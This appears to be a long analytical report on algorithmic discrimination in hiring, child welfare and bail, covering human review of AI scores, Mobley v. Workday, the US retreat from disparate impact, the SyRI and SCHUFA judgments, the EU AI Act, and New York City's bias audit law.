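All these studies evaluate decisions using incomplete records. If a hotline worker doesn't refer a family for investigation, nobody learns what an investigation would have found. If a defendant is jailed, nobody can observe whether they would have missed a court date. Jobindex does not know which of its contacted candidates got the job, or how the others would have performed in it. Error rates therefore depend on assumptions about what would have happened if the decisions had been different.

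The problem is worst when a study evaluates decisions that nobody made. To estimate the accuracy of the Allegheny score alone, Cheng and colleagues sometimes had to judge a hypothetical investigation by what happened to a child staff had not investigated. But not investigating a child makes removal less likely and another report more likely. This is a good reason to put little weight on either of their accuracy results.

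Missing outcomes also make it hard to tell whether a racial gap reflects discrimination or a difference in risk. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull addressed this problem for bail in New York City, where courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, so the behaviour of people released by lenient judges helps researchers estimate the risk among those whom stricter judges detain. They concluded that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants came from the disparate impact of the judges' decisions.

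Rittenhouse and colleagues adapted a related method to Allegheny County, but could estimate only a range because the county does not assign reports to staff at random. Among children with the same risk of entering foster care if left at home, the racial gap in investigations fell from about 9 or 10 percentage points to 6 or 7. This finding partly addresses the worry that the smaller gap left endangered Black children unprotected. However, the researchers treated every foster care placement as evidence of serious mistreatment, and two caseworkers told Cheng and colleagues that children often enter care for other reasons.

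### Conditions for useful review

No study changed the conditions of review one at a time, so explaining why review worked better in some places than others is partly a matter of judgement. The most important condition is probably access to information that the model lacks, because a reviewer who sees only a score has no basis for deciding when to reject it. Allegheny's staff could hear the caller's allegation and inspect the original records, and they knew which families the county's data covered poorly.

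Time probably matters too, because reviewers need it to use such information. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention time as one reason staff could overcome the technical fault. At Jobindex, the ratio was closest to equality at the stage where recruiters had examined candidates most carefully. It also varied from month to month, and Kaya and Bogers think this may be because recruiters spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods.

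Reviewers also need the authority to override the system, but Kentucky's judges had that authority and used it unequally. Allegheny's process was more demanding. At least two people considered each report, colleagues often discussed doubtful cases, and supervisors had to document why they rejected a mandatory label. They still rejected about a third of those labels. An agency that records overrides can also compare them by race, which would reveal a pattern like Kentucky's that cannot be seen in any single case.

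Feedback is the condition with the least evidence. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that Allegheny's call workers did not normally learn what happened to the families they had assessed. Jobindex's recruiters can see whether candidates respond, but they rarely learn who gets hired. Review can evidently do some good without feedback, but a worker who repeatedly overrides the system in the wrong cases has little chance of finding out.

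Allegheny's first users had learned to assess families before the tool existed, and that experience may be hard to preserve. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions without them. If this is because newcomers never learned to decide unaided, review will weaken as senior staff leave, even though the written procedure stays the same.

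## What statutes and court cases have required

Companies often have a written procedure for human review only because a law requires one. Laws against discrimination by algorithms work in two ways. *Liability* lets an injured person, or an agency acting for the public, sue a deployer or developer after the harm, and the claimant usually has to prove most of the case. *Duties* require companies to take certain steps before or during an algorithm's use, such as examining their data or appointing a reviewer. A regulator has to prove only that the company failed to take those steps, not that anyone suffered discrimination. Duties are therefore easier to enforce, but a company can fulfil them and still discriminate.

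### What a claimant must prove

In a US disparate impact case, the claimant first has to show a significant disparity affecting a protected group, a specific practice or selection criterion, and a causal link between the two. Judge Rita Lin listed these requirements in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The employer has to justify the practice only after the claimant has shown all three.

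Algorithms make all three harder to show. A rejected applicant cannot see how the software scored anyone else. The employer may never have recorded applicants' ages or disabilities, so the data needed for a comparison may not exist. Each customer can configure the same product differently, so the claimant has to work out which version caused the harm. If a recruiter made the final choice, the employer can argue that the recruiter, not the software, caused the harm.

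A claimant who gets past these obstacles may still have to identify a less discriminatory alternative. Machine learning should make this easier, because a developer can train many models and compare them. Rodolfa and colleagues found corrections that caused almost no loss of precision. But they had the data and the models, which a claimant has to obtain through the court. They also set separate thresholds for each group, which a court might regard as disparate treatment. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights concedes in *Trump's Executive Order*, its defence of disparate impact law, that proving an alternative can be complicated and expensive.

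An employer that discovers a disparity and corrects it also takes a legal risk. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because almost all the high scorers were white and none were Black, and it feared a disparate impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who had passed. The city had not properly checked whether the exam was related to the job or whether a fairer one existed, so it lacked a strong basis for believing it would lose such a suit. The case involved no algorithm, but it means an employer is probably safer choosing a fairer model before anyone applies than cancelling a model's results after seeing who did well.

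### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most closely watched American case concerns Workday, whose software employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software and been rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m., which suggested that nobody had read it. Another application was for a job at Hewlett Packard Enterprise with requirements much like those of the job he was already doing there as a contractor.

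The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace (2024), it found that his own experience was not enough to show a broad disparity, and that he had not made clear which tools he considered discriminatory or who was using them. Mobley added more detail, and in July 2024 Judge Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed. She compared his record to that of a hundred similar applicants all rejected by a single employer.

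This inference was enough to keep the case alive, but it would be weak evidence at a trial. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, gives figures that the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness. In 2024, employers received more than 356 million applications through the software and made more than 27 million job offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance, only about one person in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. In a field where 2 per cent of applications succeed, 13 per cent of people would. Telling a biased tool from a competitive job market therefore requires success rates for whole groups, not one person's record.

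Workday also argued that the discrimination statutes did not apply to it because it was a software vendor. Those statutes define an employer as including "any agent" of an employer. Judge Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers have handed over to it a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting candidates. She said that if an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because its product takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

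Her main reason was that excluding vendors would leave a gap in the law. Suppose a vendor knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, and its customers do not know this. The customers have no discriminatory intent, so if the law does not cover the vendor either, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. She still dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, because even if Workday knew that its tools had unequal effects, that would not mean it intended them. Mobley can ask to revive those claims if evidence of intent emerges.

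Most later rulings have gone against Workday:

- In May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the standard for this step as a "low bar".
- In March 2026 Judge Lin held that the federal age discrimination statute allows disparate impact claims by job applicants, as HR Dive reported. Mealey's' *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) records that Workday then failed to get permission for an early appeal.
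- In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law on behalf of people across the country. According to Miller (2026), in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*, she accepted the allegation that Workday had taken part in the misconduct from its California headquarters.

The June ruling also let a claim about proxies for disability go ahead. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, from the law firm Duane Morris, explains that one plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that the software can infer such conditions from employment gaps or medical leave. Workday objected only that the plaintiff had added this theory without permission, so the court has not examined whether the software does this.

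In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the great majority of these people. Two different companies built the three disputed features, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. The data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, so their expert did not analyse age. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation.

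The missing ages are a serious problem for the plaintiffs, since nobody can calculate an age disparity without them. Workday is less persuasive when it points out that the people who joined the suit reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. People join such a suit because employers rejected or ignored them, so they would report those outcomes whether or not the features were biased. A better test would compare selection rates by age among all applicants before and after an employer switched a feature on.

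Human review is also part of Workday's defence. The company told Fortune (2025) that its customers keep "full control and human oversight" of hiring. In both of the large hiring experiments, however, people passed on at least some of an AI's bias, so a recruiter's involvement does not show that the software was harmless, even if the recruiter made the final decision. Human review also makes harm harder to prove, because the plaintiffs have to separate the software's effect from the judgement of recruiters at hundreds of employers. A hearing on both of Workday's requests is due on 9 March 2027. The case will be four years old by then, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

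### The US retreat from disparate impact

While this case was moving forward, the federal government was abandoning the legal theory behind it. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. An executive order can't repeal a statute, but it can direct the agencies that enforce one. This order told them to give such cases low priority and to start removing disparate impact from their regulations. They then took these steps:

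- **Justice Department, December 2025.** It repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. The repeal took effect immediately, without public comment.
- **Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, April 2026.** It removed disparate impact from its rules on lending, with effect from 21 July. Husch Blackwell notes that the bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The consumer-law group NCLC objects that the change contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators.
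- **Transportation Department, June 2026.** It announced that it was withdrawing part of its civil rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- **Education Department, July 2026.** It stopped treating school policies with unequal effects as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports.
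- **Federal Trade Commission, August 2026.** Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* describes its decision to stop bringing such cases, on the ground that they exceed its authority.
- **EEOC, 2026.** After withdrawing older guidance in June, it sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines on hiring practices too, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The same agency had earlier supported Mobley.

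The White House defends the order in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). It argues that employers who can be held liable for unequal results will adjust their decisions by race to avoid being sued, which violates the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment. The Leadership Conference replies that only a significant disparity can support a claim, and that employers acting in good faith can usually justify their practices easily. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims in housing, although opponents argued that such claims were unconstitutional.

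The strength of the White House's argument depends on which correction an employer makes. The argument has some force against separate thresholds for each race, which treat people with the same score differently. It is much weaker against dropping commuting distance as an input or choosing a better target variable, because these changes apply the same rule to everyone.

In its June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department also proposed an easier test for employers, who would only need to show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. Almost any model that predicts something relevant to the job would pass, including one that relies heavily on proxies for race. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not change the employment discrimination statute or end claims brought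 by private individuals or under state law.

The retreat therefore matters most where individuals cannot sue. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2001, only the federal government has been able to enforce the disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money, which include many hospitals, universities and police forces. With those rules gone, a patient or student disadvantaged by a hospital's or university's algorithm would generally have to prove intent to discriminate or sue under some other law. Rejected job applicants can still sue, but probably without the government's help.

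Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. A test that finds a disparity could help a private claimant, but correcting the disparity could now attract criticism from the government. An employer that never tests avoids both problems, at least until someone sues, so companies have less incentive to look for discrimination early.

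### The SyRI judgment

A Dutch case went much further than any American one has, and the claimants did not have to prove that anyone had suffered discrimination. The government used a system called SyRI (System Risk Indication) to combine personal data from different public bodies and identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil-society groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers challenged the legislation that authorised it. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

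The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that the government may use new technology for it, but it objected to the secrecy around SyRI. The government would not disclose the risk model, partly because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection, and it did not notify the people SyRI flagged. The court therefore could not check how the system worked or even determine what kind of technology it was. SyRI had also targeted poorer neighbourhoods, and the court saw a risk that it would unintentionally discriminate against people with low incomes or an immigrant background. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated, because nobody outside the government had the information needed to tell.

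Secrecy thus weakens the claim of Mobley and his fellow plaintiffs, who lack data, but it counted against the government in The Hague, because a state has to justify interfering with private life. The Hague court's approach suits algorithms that outsiders cannot inspect. However, it relied on a human right that people hold against the state, so it would not transfer easily to a private employer.

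The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. This changed decisions, because officials could no longer use the system to choose whom to investigate. But the court had struck down only the legal basis for SyRI, not risk scoring in general, so Dutch cities could still use their own models, as Amsterdam did when it tried to build a fair one.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest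 the decision.

A company may try to avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding an employee who approves whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the score to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. The agency gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the lender made the decision, not SCHUFA.

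The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to answer her properly. SCHUFA could have said it had not made the decision, and the lender could have said it did not know how the score worked. Judge Lin feared a similar gap in American law, in which the vendor would escape liability because it was not the employer, and the employer would escape it because it knew nothing.

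Under the judgment, how people actually use a system's output matters more than the written procedure. The participants in Wilson and colleagues' study and the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study all had the final say. The participants followed the AI closely and would probably count as drawing strongly on it, but the professionals often departed from it and might not. A claimant would therefore need evidence of how often staff depart from a score, which usually only the deployer has.

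Article 22 is also of limited use against discrimination. It lets a person contest one decision but does not require anyone to compare outcomes across groups. Its main safeguard is a human reviewer, who may be no fairer than the score.

### Duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 works mainly by imposing duties. The strictest apply to *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, public benefits and policing. Two provisions directly concern discrimination.

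Article 10, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires developers to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take suitable steps to prevent and reduce them. In exceptional cases, they may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, for this purpose, which allows them to measure gaps between groups.

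Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate provision requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

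Both articles apply early enough to influence a system's design, while a court case usually comes too late. But neither sets a maximum disparity or specifies a measure of fairness. A developer that examines its data carefully, documents the result and appoints trained overseers may have complied even if one group still fares much worse. The duty on automation bias is also based on the idea that being aware of the bias helps, which Vicente and Matute's experiment only partly supports.

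Nobody knows yet how well these duties work, because they have never applied. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July, postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. One reason the European Commission gave for a delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready.

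### Colorado, California and Illinois

Colorado passed the broadest American law of this kind in 2024. It covered AI systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, a term that included unlawful disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. Deployers had several specific duties:

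- assess the system's impact at least once a year, and again after a substantial change
- tell people that they were using the system to make a decision about them
- after an unfavourable decision, give reasons and a chance to correct wrong data
- allow an appeal, with human review if technically feasible
- report any algorithmic discrimination they discovered to the state's attorney general within 90 days

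Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it. A deployer that had carried out its specific duties would have been presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

Colorado first postponed the Act from February to 30 June 2026. The AI company xAI sued over it, and the US Justice Department intervened in the case. This was in line with Trump's instruction to the Attorney General in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. On 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the Act was due to start, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repeals and replaces it from 1 January 2027. The Act's general duty of care therefore produced no evidence about discrimination.

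California and Illinois took the simpler route of extending their existing discrimination laws to AI in employment. Under California regulations in force since October 2025, employers must keep records from automated decision systems for four years, and courts can consider whether an employer tested for bias. This could help with the shortage of data facing the plaintiffs in the Workday case. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell workers and applicants when they use it. It also bans the use of postcodes as a proxy for a protected group, but a model can still learn other, less well-known proxies.

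### The dispute over cost and vagueness

Technology companies and business groups objected to Colorado's Act mainly because it was costly and vague. Annual assessments cost money whether or not a system discriminates, and a small company has fewer customers to spread the expense over. Different rules in each state multiply the work. The Act also left companies to guess what "reasonable care" and a "foreseeable" risk would mean in practice. Polis shared some of these worries when he signed it in 2024. He told legislators that it might hold back an important industry and that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent.

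Civil-rights groups answer that disparate impact has been part of American law for decades and that courts already know how to apply it. The Leadership Conference stresses that the law does not demand equal results and allows considerable variation before a practice needs any justification. Going without regulation also imposes burdens. If companies do not test their systems, the people they reject are harmed by undetected errors and bear the expense of lawsuits like Mobley's.

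The objection about vagueness is the stronger of the two. Chouldechova's result means that a lender or employer often cannot satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness at once, so a company told only to avoid discrimination cannot be sure which measure a regulator will choose. Legislators could name a measure, as New York City's audit law does, but companies might then improve only that measure. Withdrawing rules does not bring certainty either. Husch Blackwell reports that former EEOC leaders think the Justice Department's opinion puts employers at risk, because they may rely on it and then lose to a private claimant.

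Because of the postponements and the repeal, there are no figures on how much discrimination the duties would have prevented, so the objection about cost is hard to assess.

### What court records can reveal

Court records show what the law requires more reliably than they show whether anyone is better off. A complaint contains allegations, and a court deciding whether a case may proceed assumes they are true. Even a ruling for the plaintiffs may include little information about outcomes. The SyRI judgment ended a system, but the court did not count how many people the system had wrongly flagged, or check whether the investigators who replaced it treated poor neighbourhoods any better.

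Court records also leave out what happens outside court. If a company drops a proxy because it fears liability, as Evolv dropped commuting distance, the law has worked but no judgment records it. The records also omit people who never learn that an algorithm rejected them, and including their cases would make the law look less effective. The number of lawsuits doesn't show which of these happens more often.

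A fair test of a legal duty would follow the same employers before and after it takes effect and compare them with similar employers elsewhere. Illinois and California now make such a test possible in principle, if employers record whom they reject as well as whom they hire. Meta's settlement with the Justice Department over housing advertisements is unusual because it required the system's results to be measured. New York City's law has been in force since 2023, long enough for inspectors and researchers to check whether employers obey it.

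## New York City's bias audit law under inspection

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain hiring software tested for bias every year and to publish the results. The City Council passed it in late 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. Researchers have since searched for the audits, read them and interviewed people who produce them. State auditors have checked how well the city enforces the law.

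### What employers must do

The law applies to *automated employment decision tools*. These are programs that use machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify candidates for hiring or promotion, and that replace or "substantially assist" human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says that a program meets this test only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Another law firm, Fisher Phillips, adds that the law exempts software that invites people to apply or scans a bank of résumés.

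An employer that uses a covered tool must:

- have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios every year by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined
- post a summary of the latest audit on its website
- tell candidates that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses

The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, point out that the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one vacancy or one applicant. Candidates cannot sue under the law. They can ask for a different selection process, but the employer need not offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. The audit leaves out age and disability, so it would not reveal two of the disparities the plaintiffs allege in the Workday case.

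Whether the law applies depends on how an employer's staff use the software. Two employers can buy the same program and only one will need an audit, because the other can say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several. But a recruiter's involvement is a poor reason for an exemption, since Wilson and colleagues found that people who make the final decision can still pass on an AI's bias.

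### An invented audit

Suppose an insurance company uses software to choose which applicants to interview. Last year, 2,020 applicants stated their race or ethnicity, and the auditor calculated these figures:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 500 | 190 | 38% | 0.95 |
| Hispanic | 200 | 70 | 35% | 0.88 |
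| Black | 300 | 90 | 30% | 0.75 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 20 | 5 | 25% | left out |

Under the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb in US employment law, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination and needs a closer look. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.75. The company can still post the table, notify candidates and keep using the software, because Local Law 144 requires it to publish the ratios but sets no minimum. The auditor may leave out the last group because it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, although its ratio would have been the lowest in the table.

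The company may be able to publish a higher ratio without changing anything, because the city's rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose a second employer interviews a larger share of its applicants, and the software selects 1,000 of its 2,000 white applicants and 480 of its 1,000 Black applicants. In the pooled data, the selection rates are 47 per cent for white applicants and 44 per cent for Black applicants, and the ratio for Black applicants rises to 0.94. The insurance company can post that figure although its own ratio is still 0.75.

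Missing data can distort the result too. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) calculate how far a ratio could move if all the applicants whose race is unknown belonged to one group and the other groups' rates stayed the same. Suppose another 100 people applied without stating their race. If all 100 were Hispanic and the software rejected them, the Hispanic selection rate would be 70/300, or 23 per cent, and the ratio would fall from 0.88 to 0.58. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.42. Such extremes are unlikely. If the 100 were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, about ten would be Hispanic and the ratio could fall only to 0.83.

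Some tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may be far from the threshold the employer uses. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 510 men and 490 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.96. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 130 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.54, but the published audit would not show it.

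### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker might. The students checked 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates, and spent up to 30 minutes on each. Only 18 of these employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report.

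These figures do not prove that any employer broke the law. An employer without a report might not use such software, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that it is exempt. It might also be waiting for an auditor, hiding a finished audit, or posting the report where the students did not find it. A missing notice is just as ambiguous, because employers may send notices directly to applicants. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation because they do not know whether the law applies.

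Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply, but cannot calculate what share of covered employers they represent. The 18 reports would mean 90 per cent compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but 9 per cent if 200 did. Of the 26 employers that answered an email about this, 23 said the law did not apply to them, but the students had no power to check.

Employers with bad results also have a reason not to publish them. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue, and a discrimination suit can cost more than the fine, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Wright and colleagues could not find out why, and the employer may have stopped using the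 tool.

The reports that did appear were mostly favourable, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Employers with good results were probably more willing to publish them.

### What the auditors said

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who had worked with the law, mainly about how the audits are done. Most approved of the law's aims but did not think it was very effective. Some blamed AI vendors and large employers, which had lobbied for a narrower definition of the tools the law covers. In public comments on the city's draft rules, civil-society groups asked it to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves. The city kept the test, as industry wanted.

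Auditors also had trouble getting data. The law places its duties on the employer, but the vendor that built the tool often holds the records and may refuse to share them. One auditor said that getting vendors to cooperate was among the biggest obstacles to compliance. The city gave so little guidance on choosing data that, according to the same auditor, anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick records that gave "stellar results".

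The city's rules forbid auditors from guessing people's race or sex, but interviewees said that some auditors still inferred them from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women, because half the national population is. If a company assigned sexes to its applicants at random, the impact ratio would be close to 1 no matter how biased the software was.

Interviewees disagreed on what an independent auditor is. Some thought that an auditor should only measure and report, while others also advised the clients they audited on how to improve. A few early audits were done by another department of the audited company. Advice can help a company fix a bias it discovers, but an auditor who hopes to sell more services has less reason to report bad news.

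These interviews took place in the first six months of enforcement, and many participants earned money from the law. Their complaints are still credible, because most of them had an interest in defending the audits they sold.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. About 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies had published one, although an industry report found that more than 98 per cent use software to manage applications. Not all such software scores candidates, so the gap between these figures does not measure violations.

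In this larger collection, 53 per cent of audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure and Wright and colleagues' total of only nine low ratios can both be true, because one counts audits and the other counts ratios. The 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues analysed contained about 30 ratios each, and 2.3 per cent of those ratios were low. If low ratios are scattered at random at that rate, about half of all reports with 30 ratios will contain at least one. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, and none came from comparisons by sex alone.

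The audits had more basic problems than low ratios:

- **Missing applicants.** In 83 per cent of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several this was true of far more applicants than not. Under the most extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the others, 28 per cent could have been.
- **Invented data.** About 16 per cent of reports used "test data" instead of records of real applicants. The rules allow this when there are too few records for a statistically significant audit. One auditor generated the scores with a random-number function, so the results had nothing to do with how the tool treats people.
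- **Shared results.** Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include results from the same underlying analyses of tools made by the vendor HireVue. Pooling makes this possible, but a reader can't tell how much of the data came from the employer in question.
- **Wrong comparisons.** In 54 per cent of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1. That is impossible if the auditor divides by the rate of the most selected group, as the law requires.

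Some companies still presented their audits as proof of fairness, but audits used this way are fixes in name only. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor passed tools even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.

### Inspecting the inspectors

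In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the review called this enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. The department's staff had not followed their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped them judge the statistics.

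Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and publication. Both write for DCI, a consulting firm that sells such audits and conducted a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. They note that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits. The city therefore checked the employers that had made the most visible effort to comply, and even among them it missed most of the apparent problems.

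DCWP otherwise relied mainly on complaints, and *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post, reports that it received two in two years. One reason is that some complaints never reached the agency. When the state auditors called the city's helpline about hiring software, 75 per cent of their calls were not passed on to DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. A better helpline would solve only part of the problem, because few candidates know that software scored them and even fewer can tell whether the law covers that software.

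DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first point is weak, because null compliance would hide any widespread violations. The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to track complaints properly, consult technical experts and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to investigate why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the state had found. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the city no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the city had this power and rarely used it.

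The department has since become more assertive. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over in January 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that he has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an interest in algorithmic decision-making. The firm advises companies to list the automated employment tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* adds that his AI plan emphasises enforcing existing laws. However, the AI rule the department proposed in October 2026 concerns customer-service chatbots, as Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. More staff could improve the review of published audits, but the department will find hidden ones only if it looks for them.

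### Whether hiring has changed

None of these inquiries could establish whether employers now treat candidates more fairly. Comparing each employer's audits from year to year was difficult because Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 report to match only 13 of the 25 from 2023. Some of the new reports seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones, and others mixed old and new data. Most tools had no version number, so a better ratio could result from better software, different applicants or a different choice of records.

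One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere, which is the clearest sign of a change in behaviour. This removed any bias in the software from its New York hiring, but candidates benefited only if its recruiters were less biased than the tool. The law does not require an audit of recruiters, so nobody outside the company can compare their bias with the tool's. The company could do so by comparing selection rates in New York with those at its other offices, before and after the change.

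The law also relied on candidates to read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools, which was never very realistic. Trained students often failed to find an audit in half an hour, and the audits they did find did not explain the figures well enough to guide a decision. A candidate who needs a job may apply anyway, and a candidate who asks for a human reviewer has no figures on how biased that reviewer might be.

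### The case for a flawed first attempt

Defenders of the law can point to an auditing trade and a body of public data that did not exist before. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the law was like the first pancake, which is always bad but makes the later ones better. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditing organisations and turned their reports into an open dataset. Much of the criticism depends on data the law made public. For example, the law requires audits to include the number of applicants missing from the calculations, so researchers know how many there were.

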